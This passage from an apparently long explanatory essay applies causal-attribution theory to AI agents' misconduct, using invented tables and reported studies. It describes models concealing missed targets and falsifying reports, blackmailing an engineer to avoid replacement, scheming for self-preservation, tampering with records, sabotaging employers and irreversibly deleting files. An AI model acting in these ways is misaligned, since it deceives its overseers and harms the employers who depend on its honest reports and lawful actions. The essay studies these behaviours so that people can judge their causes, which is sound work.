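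The company can run two models on identical copies of the buyer's job at the same time. It could not compare human buyers as cleanly, because it cannot seat two people at the same desk on the same day with the same unread messages, and a new recruit often hears why the last buyer left. The comparison can still favor the model that held the role first. If staff spent months adjusting the instructions until model A followed them well, model B may misunderstand some of the same instructions.

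### Main effects and interactions

The experiments by Cheng and Novick with invented customs relied on a way of calculating what each factor contributes. Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, set it out for any possible cause. They begin with how often the effect occurs when a factor *i* is present and subtract how often it occurs when the factor is absent. The result is called a main-effect contrast:

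Δp(*i*) = p(*i*) − p(not *i*)

The factor makes the effect more likely if the contrast is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the contrast is close to zero, the factor is irrelevant within the set of cases being compared, which Cheng and Novick call the focal set.

Sometimes a factor matters only in combination with another, as when a person is allergic to one particular substance. The interaction contrast measures this by subtracting one difference from another:

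Δp(*i*, *j*) = [p(*i*, *j*) − p(not *i*, *j*)] − [p(*i*, not *j*) − p(not *i*, not *j*)]

Let *i* be the use of model A instead of model B, and let *j* be a role whose instructions offer a bonus for meeting the target. The first bracket is how much more often A hides failures than B does in the bonus role. The second bracket is the same difference in other roles. If the bonus has the same effect on both models, the brackets are equal and the interaction contrast is zero.

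The next three tables use invented figures. Each shows the percentage of runs in which a model conceals a missed target, with equal numbers of runs in every cell.

Invented table 1

| | Bonus-paid role | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 10% |
| Model B | 55% | 8% |

The role contrast is the difference between the column averages. The bonus-paid role averages 57.5 percent and the other roles average 9 percent, so the contrast is 48.5 points. The model contrast is the difference between the row averages, which are 35 percent for A and 31.5 percent for B, so it is 3.5 points. A's concealment rate is 5 points higher than B's with the bonus and 2 points higher without it, so the interaction contrast is 3 points.

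In Kelley's terms, consensus and distinctiveness are both high, which suggests that the role causes the concealment. Replacing A with B in the bonus-paid role would reduce concealment only from 60 to 55 percent. If the bonus is what makes that role different, removing it would reduce A's concealment to about 10 percent.

Invented table 2

| | Bonus-paid role | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 58% |
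| Model B | 5% | 4% |

Here the model contrast is 54.5 points, the role contrast is 1.5 and the interaction contrast is 1. Consensus and distinctiveness are both low, as when John laughs at everyone and nobody else laughs. Rewriting the bonus scheme would achieve almost nothing, so the remedy has to target A in every job it does.

Invented table 3

| | Bonus-paid role | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
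| Model A | 60% | 5% |
| Model B | 6% | 4% |

Concealment is high only when A works in the bonus-paid role. A's rate is 54 points higher than B's in that role but only 1 point higher elsewhere, so the interaction contrast is 53 points. The cause is the pairing of this model with this role, just as the cause is the pairing of Ralph with Joan when neither stumbles with anyone else. Changing either the model or the role removes most of the problem, so the company can choose the cheaper remedy, provided it does not later give A another job with a similar bonus.

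A manager has to look at the interaction contrast in this table first, because the main-effect contrasts are misleading on their own. A is almost as honest as B in the other roles, and the bonus hardly affects B. But the main-effect contrasts, 27.5 points for the model and 28.5 for the role, suggest that A is fairly dishonest everywhere and that the bonus makes every model somewhat less honest.

The column for other roles can also obscure differences between jobs. If A conceals failures in 10 percent of runs there, it may do so at that rate in each of ten jobs, or in every run of one job and never in the other nine. The company would need to look at each job separately to tell which.

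Published tests contain cases like the first and third tables. Xu and colleagues gave nine models pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version added something that might induce deception, such as a reward or weak checking. On long tasks with several stages, DeepSeek V4-Flash deceived in 50.5 percent of the neutral versions and 98.5 percent of the versions with an inducement, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 54.7 and 97.1 percent. The contrast for the inducement is about 45 points, while the two models differ by only 1.4 points on average and the interaction contrast is 5.6 points. All nine models deceived more when the inducement was present, by at least 8 points in each kind of task, and none had rates as similar across the two versions as model A's in the second table.

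KnownLieBench includes two models whose results resemble the third table. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in about 53 percent of cases when its instructions mentioned the employer's interest, and in about 2 percent when they did not. GPT-5.5 made no false claims in either case. The interaction contrast is therefore about 51 percentage points, and either removing the stated interest or switching to GPT-5.5 would have prevented nearly all the false claims.

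Which of two models deceives more can depend on the kind of task. With the inducements present, Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 80.6 percent of tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, and in 21.9 percent of coding tasks. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 36.2 and 68.1 percent. Averaged over the two kinds of task, the models differ by less than 1 point, but the interaction contrast is about 91 points. A company that compared only the averages would think the choice of model did not matter, but assigning each model to the kind of task where it deceives more, rather than the reverse, would roughly double the rate of deception in tool tasks and triple it in coding tasks.

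### How much evidence the contrasts need

Random variation affects contrasts more than single rates, because each contrast combines the uncertainty of several cells. With 100 runs per cell, the margin of error in the first invented table is about 8 points for the main-effect contrasts and about 16 for the interaction contrast. The 3.5-point difference between the models could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs per cell, the margins fall to about 2.5 and 5 points. The difference between the models would then be just large enough to count as real, but the interaction would not.

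Real tests often have far fewer runs. KnownLieBench repeated part of its experiment with three models. In the repeat, a given model's rate of false claims in a given job changed by 9 points on average in cases where the instructions mentioned only the employer's interest. Each rate came from eight cases, so a single case changed the rate by 12.5 points. This variation could explain a gap of 10 points in one job, but the gap between 0 and 53 percent across all the jobs is far too large. Mehta estimates that ranking models from one run per question puts them in the wrong order 29.3 percent of the time.

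Researchers often report how much of the total variation the model, the role and their interaction each account for, as McArthur did for her three patterns. For example, *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models instructed to show a certain personality trait with models given no such instruction, each in the role of an open-ended chat partner, salesperson or customer. For openness, the role had the largest effect. For conscientiousness, the interaction between instruction and role had the largest effect, so the same instruction had different effects in different roles.

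These shares depend on what the experimenter chose to include. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, the share of variation associated with an agent's own model rose from 10.2 percent in two-model simulations to 31.7 percent in four-model ones, while the share for persona fell from 8.6 to 5.6 percent. A contrast is usually more useful to a manager because it measures how many more cases in a hundred go wrong. Other measures, such as the odds ratio, may give a different impression when rates are very low or very high.

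### When roles are not assigned at random

Most companies have work logs long before they have experiments, but the logs can lead them to blame the wrong model. Managers tend to give difficult cases to the model they trust most, and difficult cases produce more failures to hide. The figures below, again invented, show how often each of two models concealed a failure in 1,000 cases.

| | Hard cases | Easy cases | All cases |
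|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 180 of 900 (20%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 182 of 1,000 (18.2%) |
| Model B | 22 of 100 (22%) | 27 of 900 (3%) | 49 of 1,000 (4.9%) |

A conceals failures less often than B on both hard and easy cases. Its overall rate, in the right-hand column, is nearly four times B's because 90 percent of A's cases were hard, compared with 10 percent of B's. If each model had handled equal numbers of hard and easy cases, with its rate on each kind unchanged, A would have concealed failures in 11 percent of cases and B in 12.5 percent. A manager who relied on the overall rates would dismiss A, the better model, and give its hard cases to B.

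Cheng and Novick illustrate the general problem with a barometer. A falling reading often comes before a storm, so the two covary, but the drop in air pressure causes both. To test whether the reading helps cause storms, an observer can look separately at occasions when the pressure has dropped and when it has not. If the reading makes no noticeable difference to how often storms follow within either group, it is a spurious cause. The manager should likewise use the work logs to compare the models separately on hard cases and on easy cases.

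Mehta ran into this problem with real data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 86.4 percent of questions correctly when its ten runs followed at most two different paths, and 60.3 percent when they followed four or more. Varied behaviour may not itself be a sign of error, because harder questions produce both more variation and more mistakes. The accuracy gap disappeared among the easy questions, though partly because the model got over 90 percent of them right whether or not its runs varied, which left little room for a difference.

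Cases have to be grouped by something that was true before the agent acted. If the agents grade the difficulty of their own cases afterwards, a model that hides a failure may also mark the case as easy, and the comparison will mix the cause with its effects. Sorting also works only for features that somebody recorded. If A received the suppliers who send late invoices and nobody wrote that down, sorting can't account for it.

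Randomly assigning each new case to A or B deals with both problems. With enough cases, the two models will have a similar mix of hard cases, late invoices and anything else nobody thought to record. A company can do this easily with AI workers, since neither model has to relocate or retrain. It can go further and give every case to both models, using copies so that neither affects the actual accounts.

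### Causes that are always present

Comparison cannot reveal a cause that all the cases share, as with the audience that laughs at every comedian on every night. If A and B each hide missed targets in 60 percent of runs, both in the bonus-paid role and everywhere else, every contrast is zero even though the company has a serious problem.

Cheng and Novick use the formula to explain why. Calculating a contrast requires the rate at which the effect occurs without the factor. If the factor is never absent, there are no such cases, and calculating that rate would mean dividing by zero. In their example of a forest fire, only some of the occasions people normally compare have lightning, but all have oxygen. People call the lightning the cause. They treat the oxygen as an enabling condition because they know from other situations that fire needs it. In a factory that deliberately keeps oxygen out,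 the same people would call an oxygen leak the cause of a fire.

What counts as background therefore depends on the focal set. A company's AI workers may have many things in common, such as a reporting template with no space for bad news, an accounting system that rejects a missed target, or training shared by different models. None of these will show up in a comparison of the company's own models and roles, even over thousands of runs.

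When consensus and consistency are high and distinctiveness is low, people do not usually look for a shared condition. Cheng and Novick report that 45 percent of the answers in McArthur's study named the person as the cause when given this pattern. A manager may similarly blame whichever agent the accountant happened to catch.

Even so, a lack of variation can narrow the search. In *Relating Covariation Information to Causal Dimensions through Principles of Contrast and Invariance*, Van Overwalle and Heylighen argue that models such as Cheng and Novick's make too little use of Mill's method of agreement, which looks for what all the cases share. If every student fails an exam, the cause probably lies outside any one student. If John fails every exam, the cause is probably not specific to one exam. People in their experiments made such inferences. By the same reasoning, the cause of the company's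 problem is probably not peculiar to model A or to the bonus, though this does not distinguish the reporting template from the accounting system.

In one example, *EAIR* tested compensation teams under mild and strong pressure to meet targets, using ten models with three trials each at both levels. Teams exceeded the cap through individually permitted payments in 21 of 30 trials (70.0 percent) under mild pressure and 26 of 30 (86.7 percent) under strong pressure. With so few trials, the difference of 16.7 points could be due to chance. It also reflects several changes at once, because the strong version had different wording, consequences on a dashboard and warnings from a manager.

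The 70 percent under mild pressure matters more for the remedy, because easing the pressure would leave most of the overspending in place. The company would need to look at what both versions had in common. An obvious possible cause is that each agent could approve $20 on its own while several agents drew on the same $40. That arrangement was identical in all 60 trials, so comparing them can't show whether it contributed. Repeating some of the trials with one agent responsible for every payment would provide the needed comparison.

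## What agreement among copies and related models shows

Suppose the manufacturer runs a thousand copies of its purchasing agent, one for each depot, and an audit finds that nearly all of them hid their shortfalls. If human buyers had done this, it would be overwhelming evidence that something about the job was the cause. If one buyer in ten tends to hide failures, the chance that ten buyers hired separately all have that tendency is one in ten billion. But the company chooses a model only once for all the copies. If one model in ten tends to hide failures, the chance that every copy has that tendency is one in ten, whether the company runs ten copies or a thousand.

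The thousand copies are repeated runs of one model, so their agreement shows consistency, not consensus. A manager who counts them as a thousand workers will think consensus is high, blame the job, and rewrite the instructions, while the same model keeps answering customers and checking invoices.

### The effective number of observers

Pollsters face a milder version of this problem, because they learn less about a city from ten people in one household than from ten people in ten households. The usual correction is to calculate how many unrelated observers would provide as much information as the related group. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

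Suppose there are *n* observers, the observations of each have variance σ², and any two observers have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is:

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* unrelated observers has variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of observers:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation *r* among *n* observers is 0, they count as *n* independent observers, and if it is 1, they count as one. A hundred copies with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 observers, and five related models with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3. When *r* is above zero, the effective number of observers cannot exceed 1/*r*, so adding nine hundred copies to the first group would still leave it at about 1.1.

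In the purchasing case, *r* is the share of the variation in hiding that comes from differences between models, and the rest comes from chance differences between runs. If half of all models hide a shortfall 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time, *r* is 0.81, and a thousand copies of one model count as 1.2 observers of the job. If every model hides it 60 percent of the time, *r* is zero, and another copy is as informative as another model. The company cannot tell which case holds by running more copies, because estimating *r* requires other models. Copies count for less only when the question is about models in general. Separate reruns still count in full when estimating this model's rate in this job.

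Repeated runs can also share errors on particular cases. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge whether proposed answers to 250 questions matched the correct ones, with ten runs per question. On the 150 questions where half the proposed answers were right, the correlation between runs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten runs therefore provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A model that misjudged an answer once tended to misjudge it again. Similarly, averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging the guesses of different people.

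The formula is a rough guide. It assumes that all pairs of observers are about equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula compares averages directly only if the observers' errors are equally variable. It also does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

### Shared errors across developers

A manager can also consult other models, preferably from other companies, but how much they add depends on how much their errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models and 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if models picked at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on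 another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design.

Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so a measure of similarity has to remove that agreement. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtracted the agreement expected by chance from the agreement they observed, then divided the difference by its maximum possible value. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty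 explained little of this trend.

Several later studies calculated the correlations used in the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two replies was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) studied a panel that checked product labels for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions. The table includes the repeated runs for comparison. The effective number for the forecasts comes from putting that study's correlation into the formula.

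| Study | Observers | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 runs of one model | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
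| Hossain and colleagues | 5 smaller models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Buying models from different companies reduces the correlation between them less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found only a small difference, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival developers. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02 percent of such questions.

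Kim and colleagues show how this can affect job applicants. They simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Someone rejected by all 20 firms would naturally conclude that each had separately found something wrong with his CV. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, but 20 rejections are much weaker evidence of that than they seem.

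Shared errors can still come from the situation. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one, every model chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Some of that agreement arose because the questions were flawed. In those cases, it is correct to infer a stimulus cause from high consensus, as Kelley's model suggests. But difficulty alone does not seem to explain most shared errors. Kohli estimated that difficulty accounted for 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent models would have achieved on the main set of questions.

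These figures all concern mistakes in answering questions, and misconduct may be less widely shared among models. In the customer-service test described earlier, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro often made false claims and GPT-5.5 never did. A company should therefore estimate *r* from the behaviour it is worried about, if it can test enough models.

### Tendencies passed from one model to another

Two models may behave alike because one learned from the other. Developers often train a cheaper "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher" model, a practice called distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation could pass on traits the text never mentioned, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a student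 on the numbers. The student sometimes came to prefer cats too.

Subliminal learning varies a great deal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that one model, Ministral, did not show it at all. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training shortcut that adjusts a small set of added weights. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also produced it in a small model when they adjusted all its weights.

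Working habits can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete things readily, then had it do harmless office tasks. They removed every example that mentioned deletion and trained a student model on the rest. In a simulated workplace, 34 percent of the student's tasks ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6 percent for the same model without this training. A manager who saw both teacher and student deleting files might blame the filing system, even though the student had picked up the habit from the teacher.

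Dang and colleagues' main results come from students that began as copies of the teacher's original model. Transfer between unrelated models is usually weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports on a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite in 57 to 80 percent of answers, and the Llama student in a few percent. Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights, training data and design of small models separately. They found some transfer in every combination, so none of these has to be shared, but transfer was much stronger and more reliable between copies of the same model.

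Training on ordinary prose can transfer more of a teacher's disposition to a student from another model family than training on numbers does. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal. Both versions answered the same science questions, and student models were trained only on the correct answers. Tang and Yen then gave the students management decisions that set a business goal against someone's safety. A Granite model, from a different developer, avoided harm in 52 percent of decisions after learning from the more cautious teacher and in 28 percent after learning from the other. The same student showed little difference when its teachers were built from a Mistral model.

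In most of these experiments, researchers planted the tendency on purpose, so the results show that models can inherit a tendency but not how often inheritance explains agreement between commercial models. That possibility gives a manager reason to check what a second model was trained on before treating its behavior as independent evidence. He may not be able to find out, because a company that rents a model rarely sees its training data.

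### Sixteen models and two readings

The best-known example of agreement across developers comes from a study Anthropic published in 2025. It tested 16 models from at least five developers in invented situations, including one where a model could blackmail an engineer to try to avoid being replaced. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the rates for five of them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. These five may not be representative of the other eleven.

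One reading of the agreement is that the situation drove the models' behavior. Anthropic's researchers said they had deliberately limited the options and forced the models to choose between failure and harm. On this reading, almost any worker built to pursue a goal would have done the same, and the remedy is to avoid creating such jobs. The other reading is that the models share a disposition. The researchers leaned this way when they wrote that the agreement was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach" and pointed to a more basic risk from AI agents.

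The rates fit both readings because every worker in the comparison was a large language model. Their agreement is evidence against a fault specific to Anthropic or Google, but it cannot show whether the misconduct came from the pressure of the situation or from something common to all such models. It is also weaker evidence than five independent observations would be. If misconduct were as strongly correlated across models as the judging errors of the three newest models in the table, five models would provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent observers.

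Models agreed much less in later tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models 20 times each in a fraud scenario and counted how often each tampered with company records. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 in eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In a second scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its employer's work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did in 200 combined runs.

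The variation between models is hard to reconcile with the idea that these situations would compel any model to misbehave. Gemini 3 Flash tampered with records in 13 runs and its successor in none, so a model's developer is not a reliable guide to its behavior either. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they refined the scenarios on particular models and might have found equivalent failures in others if they had searched differently. Twenty runs without misbehavior are also compatible with a true rate as high as 16 percent.

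*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the 2025 scenarios, including the blackmail one, and found that models from several developers mostly refused to cause harm. This may be because developers had improved their models in general, or because the models had become familiar with a famous test. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a proper test would need harder and less public scenarios.

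### Choosing whom to compare with

Earlier versions of the same model are often the easiest comparison to arrange. If an old version reports shortfalls honestly in an identical job and the new one hides them, the job alone cannot be responsible, and the company should look at what changed in training. If both versions hide them, the company learns much less, because the cause may still lie in training data or methods they share.

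Anthropic's work after the 2025 study is an example of the informative case. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model further on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The training changed the model but not the situation, so something in the model must have contributed to the blackmail. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic's models have not resorted to blackmail in this testing since Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, and *Teaching Claude Why* found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than some later models.

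Kutasov and colleagues think that the safety training of the time covered conversation but very little work with tools. When using tools, the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction about misbehaving AIs. If other developers' models were trained on the same stories and had the same gap in safety training, a shared disposition from the same source would explain why the models agreed in 2025. However, Anthropic tested this explanation only on its own models.

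To rule out a shared source, a company would want models that were trained on separate data and had never learned from one another. If such models all hid the shortfall, inheritance would be an unlikely explanation and the job a more likely one. Fully separate models are hard to find, because most developers draw on much the same public text. Mixing kinds of model is a partial substitute. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers, but at only 0.07 between a leading model and a small, freely downloadable one. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a small model may report honestly only because it never noticed the older price list.

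Testing whether the cause is something all language models share requires a comparison with people or a very different kind of machine. If human buyers with the same target and instructions also hide their shortfalls, a trait peculiar to language models cannot fully explain the behavior, and the evidence that the job is a cause becomes much stronger. People's errors seem to overlap less than those of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so three of them would count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent observers, compared with 1.2 for its three models. Kohli estimated that ten people judging sentences were equivalent to four to six independent votes.

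If the human buyers report honestly, the result is harder to interpret. They may lack the models' disposition, but they may also be doing a different job. People can lose their salary or be prosecuted for misstating a saving, and they can ask a colleague whether the target is realistic. Before treating their honesty as evidence against the model, the company would have to give them the same messages, tools and time limits as the agent. Even then, they would still risk losing their salary or being prosecuted.

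## Whether a prompt belongs to the worker or to the situation

John brings the same sense of humour to every comedy club. Kelley's model depends on this, because an observer can separate the person from the stimulus only if the person brings the same dispositions to each stimulus. An AI worker, however, may get its character from the same document that describes its job. The purchasing agent's instructions could set a savings target and then describe the agent as a driven negotiator who hates to lose and whose first loyalty is to the purchasing department. The target looks like part of the job, while the drive and loyalty look like features of the worker, even though a manager wrote them into the instructions and can delete them before the next run.

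The comparisons so far have treated the model as the person and the whole prompt as part of the role. A company that separated person from role differently would reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

### Four candidates for the person

At least four things could take John's place.

- The weights are the same in every job and under every prompt.
- The trained persona is the character a model shows by default because its developer trained it that way, such as a polite and helpful assistant.
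- The prompted persona is the character that an operator's instructions describe, such as the driven negotiator.
- The instance has its own history, meaning the messages, files and earlier reports in front of it.

Philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, could be a mind. *The Pando Problem* contrasts two intuitive answers, the conversational partner in a single conversation and everything that runs on the same weights. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours an entity tied to the memory of one conversation. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts for any single description to fit it. The hardware is no better a candidate, since successive replies in one conversation may come from computers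 in New York, Texas and California, each also serving other people. Beckmann and Butlin add a candidate that combines two of the four above, namely all the stretches of conversation in which the same model takes on the same persona.

Loi (2026) points out in *This Is So Claude!* that people can recognise a character without knowing what has it, so a manager does not need to find a mind in an AI worker. Two systems could show the same character, and one system's character could change. But to compare cases, the manager still has to decide what to hold constant.

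The invented figures below show how often two models conceal a missed target. Model A is the one in the purchasing job. Within each column, only the model and the description of its character differ.

| | Purchasing | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A as the driven negotiator | 60% | 57% |
| Model A with no character described | 6% | 5% |
| Model B as the driven negotiator | 12% | 10% |
| Model B with no character described | 5% | 4% |

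If we treat the weights as the person, the character description is part of the situation. Model A often conceals when given that description and rarely without it, while model B rarely conceals in either case. The interaction contrast in purchasing is 47 points, so the manager should attribute the concealment to the combination of model A and that description.

If the trained persona counts as the person, the manager looks at how model A behaves as its default assistant. That assistant conceals 5 or 6 percent of the time in every job, about as often as model B's default assistant. Nothing lasting in the persona explains the false report, so the fault lies with the description the company added.

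If the prompted persona counts as the person, the manager should reach the opposite conclusion, that the negotiator is dishonest. The negotiator conceals almost as often in other jobs as in purchasing, so distinctiveness is low. The default assistant seldom conceals in the same purchasing job, so consensus is also low.

If the instance is treated as the person in Kelley's model, other copies count as other workers, and 60 percent of them would have concealed the shortfall too. Consensus is therefore fairly high, which suggests that the concealment is not peculiar to this instance. But agreement among copies cannot show whether the concealment comes from the model, its character or its job.

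An instance's history can also affect its behaviour. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 deceived people about a sabotaged test in 46.9 percent of runs when the record attributed the tampering to an earlier instance of R1, but in 7.4 percent when it attributed the tampering to a developer. They concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own past behaviour, and found no other model that did this. The record is R1's memory if we treat the instance as the person, but text the researchers planted if we treat the weights as the person.

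### How far a character travels

A persona can count as the person in Kelley's model only if its tendencies stay much the same from job to job. The available evidence on this is mixed, and it concerns personality and working style, not misconduct.

Trained personas seem fairly stable when nothing disturbs them. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models' personality scores hardly changed over repeated measurements in neutral conditions, but shifted when a model was placed in an imagined location such as a bar or a campus. The size of the shift depended on the model.

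Within one task, a prompted persona can affect a model's responses far more than the choice of model does. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models prompted to show high, moderate or low levels of ADHD traits, with a default condition for comparison. Each model wrote an account of a working day and filled in a questionnaire about itself. The persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variation in the questionnaire scores and 89.5 percent of the variation in other models' ratings of the accounts. The choice of model accounted for 0.3 and 2.6 percent, respectively.

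The same kind of instruction carried over badly when the story around the task changed. *The Story Shapes the Agent* trained a classifier to tell ten personas apart by their behaviour in one story and then tested it on another. The classifier picked the right persona 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The descriptions of the personas that did carry over named concrete actions, such as learning through conversation. When the researchers removed those words from one such persona and kept its psychological description, its consistency across stories fell by 95 percent.

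The word "driven" does not name an action, so a manager who has seen the negotiator conceal shortfalls in purchasing cannot assume that it will do the same in customer service. Asking the agent about its character may not help either. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that, in long conversations, ratings of the strongest persona fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale between the sixth and eighteenth turns, while the models' descriptions of themselves barely changed.

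### Prompt text and scheming

Prompt text can also change how often a model misbehaves. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues gave AI agents four realistic tasks, each with an opportunity to secretly pursue goals such as keeping themselves running or gaining resources. They called this scheming and measured how often it happened, usually over 100 runs of each version of a task.

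With no added text, scheming rates were close to zero, except that Gemini 3 Pro schemed in 3 percent of runs on a budget task. In those runs, it identified its own deletion as the cheapest option and falsified the data before summarising them for the user.

Hopman and colleagues then added short passages to the system prompt that encouraged the agents to act independently and pursue goals. An agent could do both while completing the task honestly. With passages adapted from earlier safety tests, Gemini 3 Pro's scheming rate on the budget task rose from 3 to 91 percent. Grok 4 schemed on all four tasks with such passages, but in only 3 to 20 percent of runs. Passages from real products, such as the coding tools Cursor and Codex, mostly left the rates near zero, but one from Comet, a web browser with an AI agent, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59 percent.

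Gemini's weights were the same at 3 percent and at 91 percent, so the added text caused the difference. But the text had much less effect on Grok 4, so the weights matter too. In the results for real products, most such text had little effect, so a company can't excuse every false report by pointing to an ambitious prompt.

With the Comet passage in place, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 59 to 3 percent when Hopman and colleagues changed the threat from deletion to replacement. It fell to 7 percent when they instead made the model's analysis one input among many rather than the deciding one. The high rate therefore depended on this model, this passage and these stakes together. Hopman and colleagues classify the system prompt and tools as agent factors, and the stakes and oversight as environment factors. A manager could reasonably count the prompt and tools as part of the environment without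 changing any of the rates.

*SchemeArena* (2026) tested five agents and found some scheming even when the researchers had switched off every factor they were studying. Scheming rose sharply in all five when the agents had a long-term goal. A goal is particularly hard to assign to either the worker or the situation. A human buyer gets a savings target from the job but brings their own desire to reach it, whereas one sentence in a prompt can supply both the target and the desire.

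### Whether variation reveals a motive

An agent told to be extroverted may joke during small talk and become businesslike in a negotiation. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) examines whether this is inconsistency or the kind of adjustment people make all the time. The same question arises about misconduct, and it has two main answers.

Behaviour can vary from one situation to another because of a motive that stays the same. A man who tips generously only when his friends are watching probably wants to impress them. His tipping has high distinctiveness, so Kelley's rule would attribute it to the situation. But the rule is based on how many situations bring out his generosity, and it leaves out what those situations have in common, which is the evidence of his motive.

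To look for motives, Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The model's files included a legal review showing that the company's main client was using its product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

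Singh and colleagues then kept the content the same and changed the email's recipient. The model disclosed the problem to the board in 88 percent of runs, to a reporter in 29 percent, to a regulator in 23 percent and to landlords in 11 percent. If the model were simply disposed to expose wrongdoing, these rates should have been more similar. The researchers concluded that the recipient's financial stake influenced the model, although removing the ethical content also cut the original rate to 35 percent.

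The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in their method. It is hard to know exactly what editing a prompt changes, and one influence can hide another. For example, moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it reduced disclosure after they had removed several other influences.

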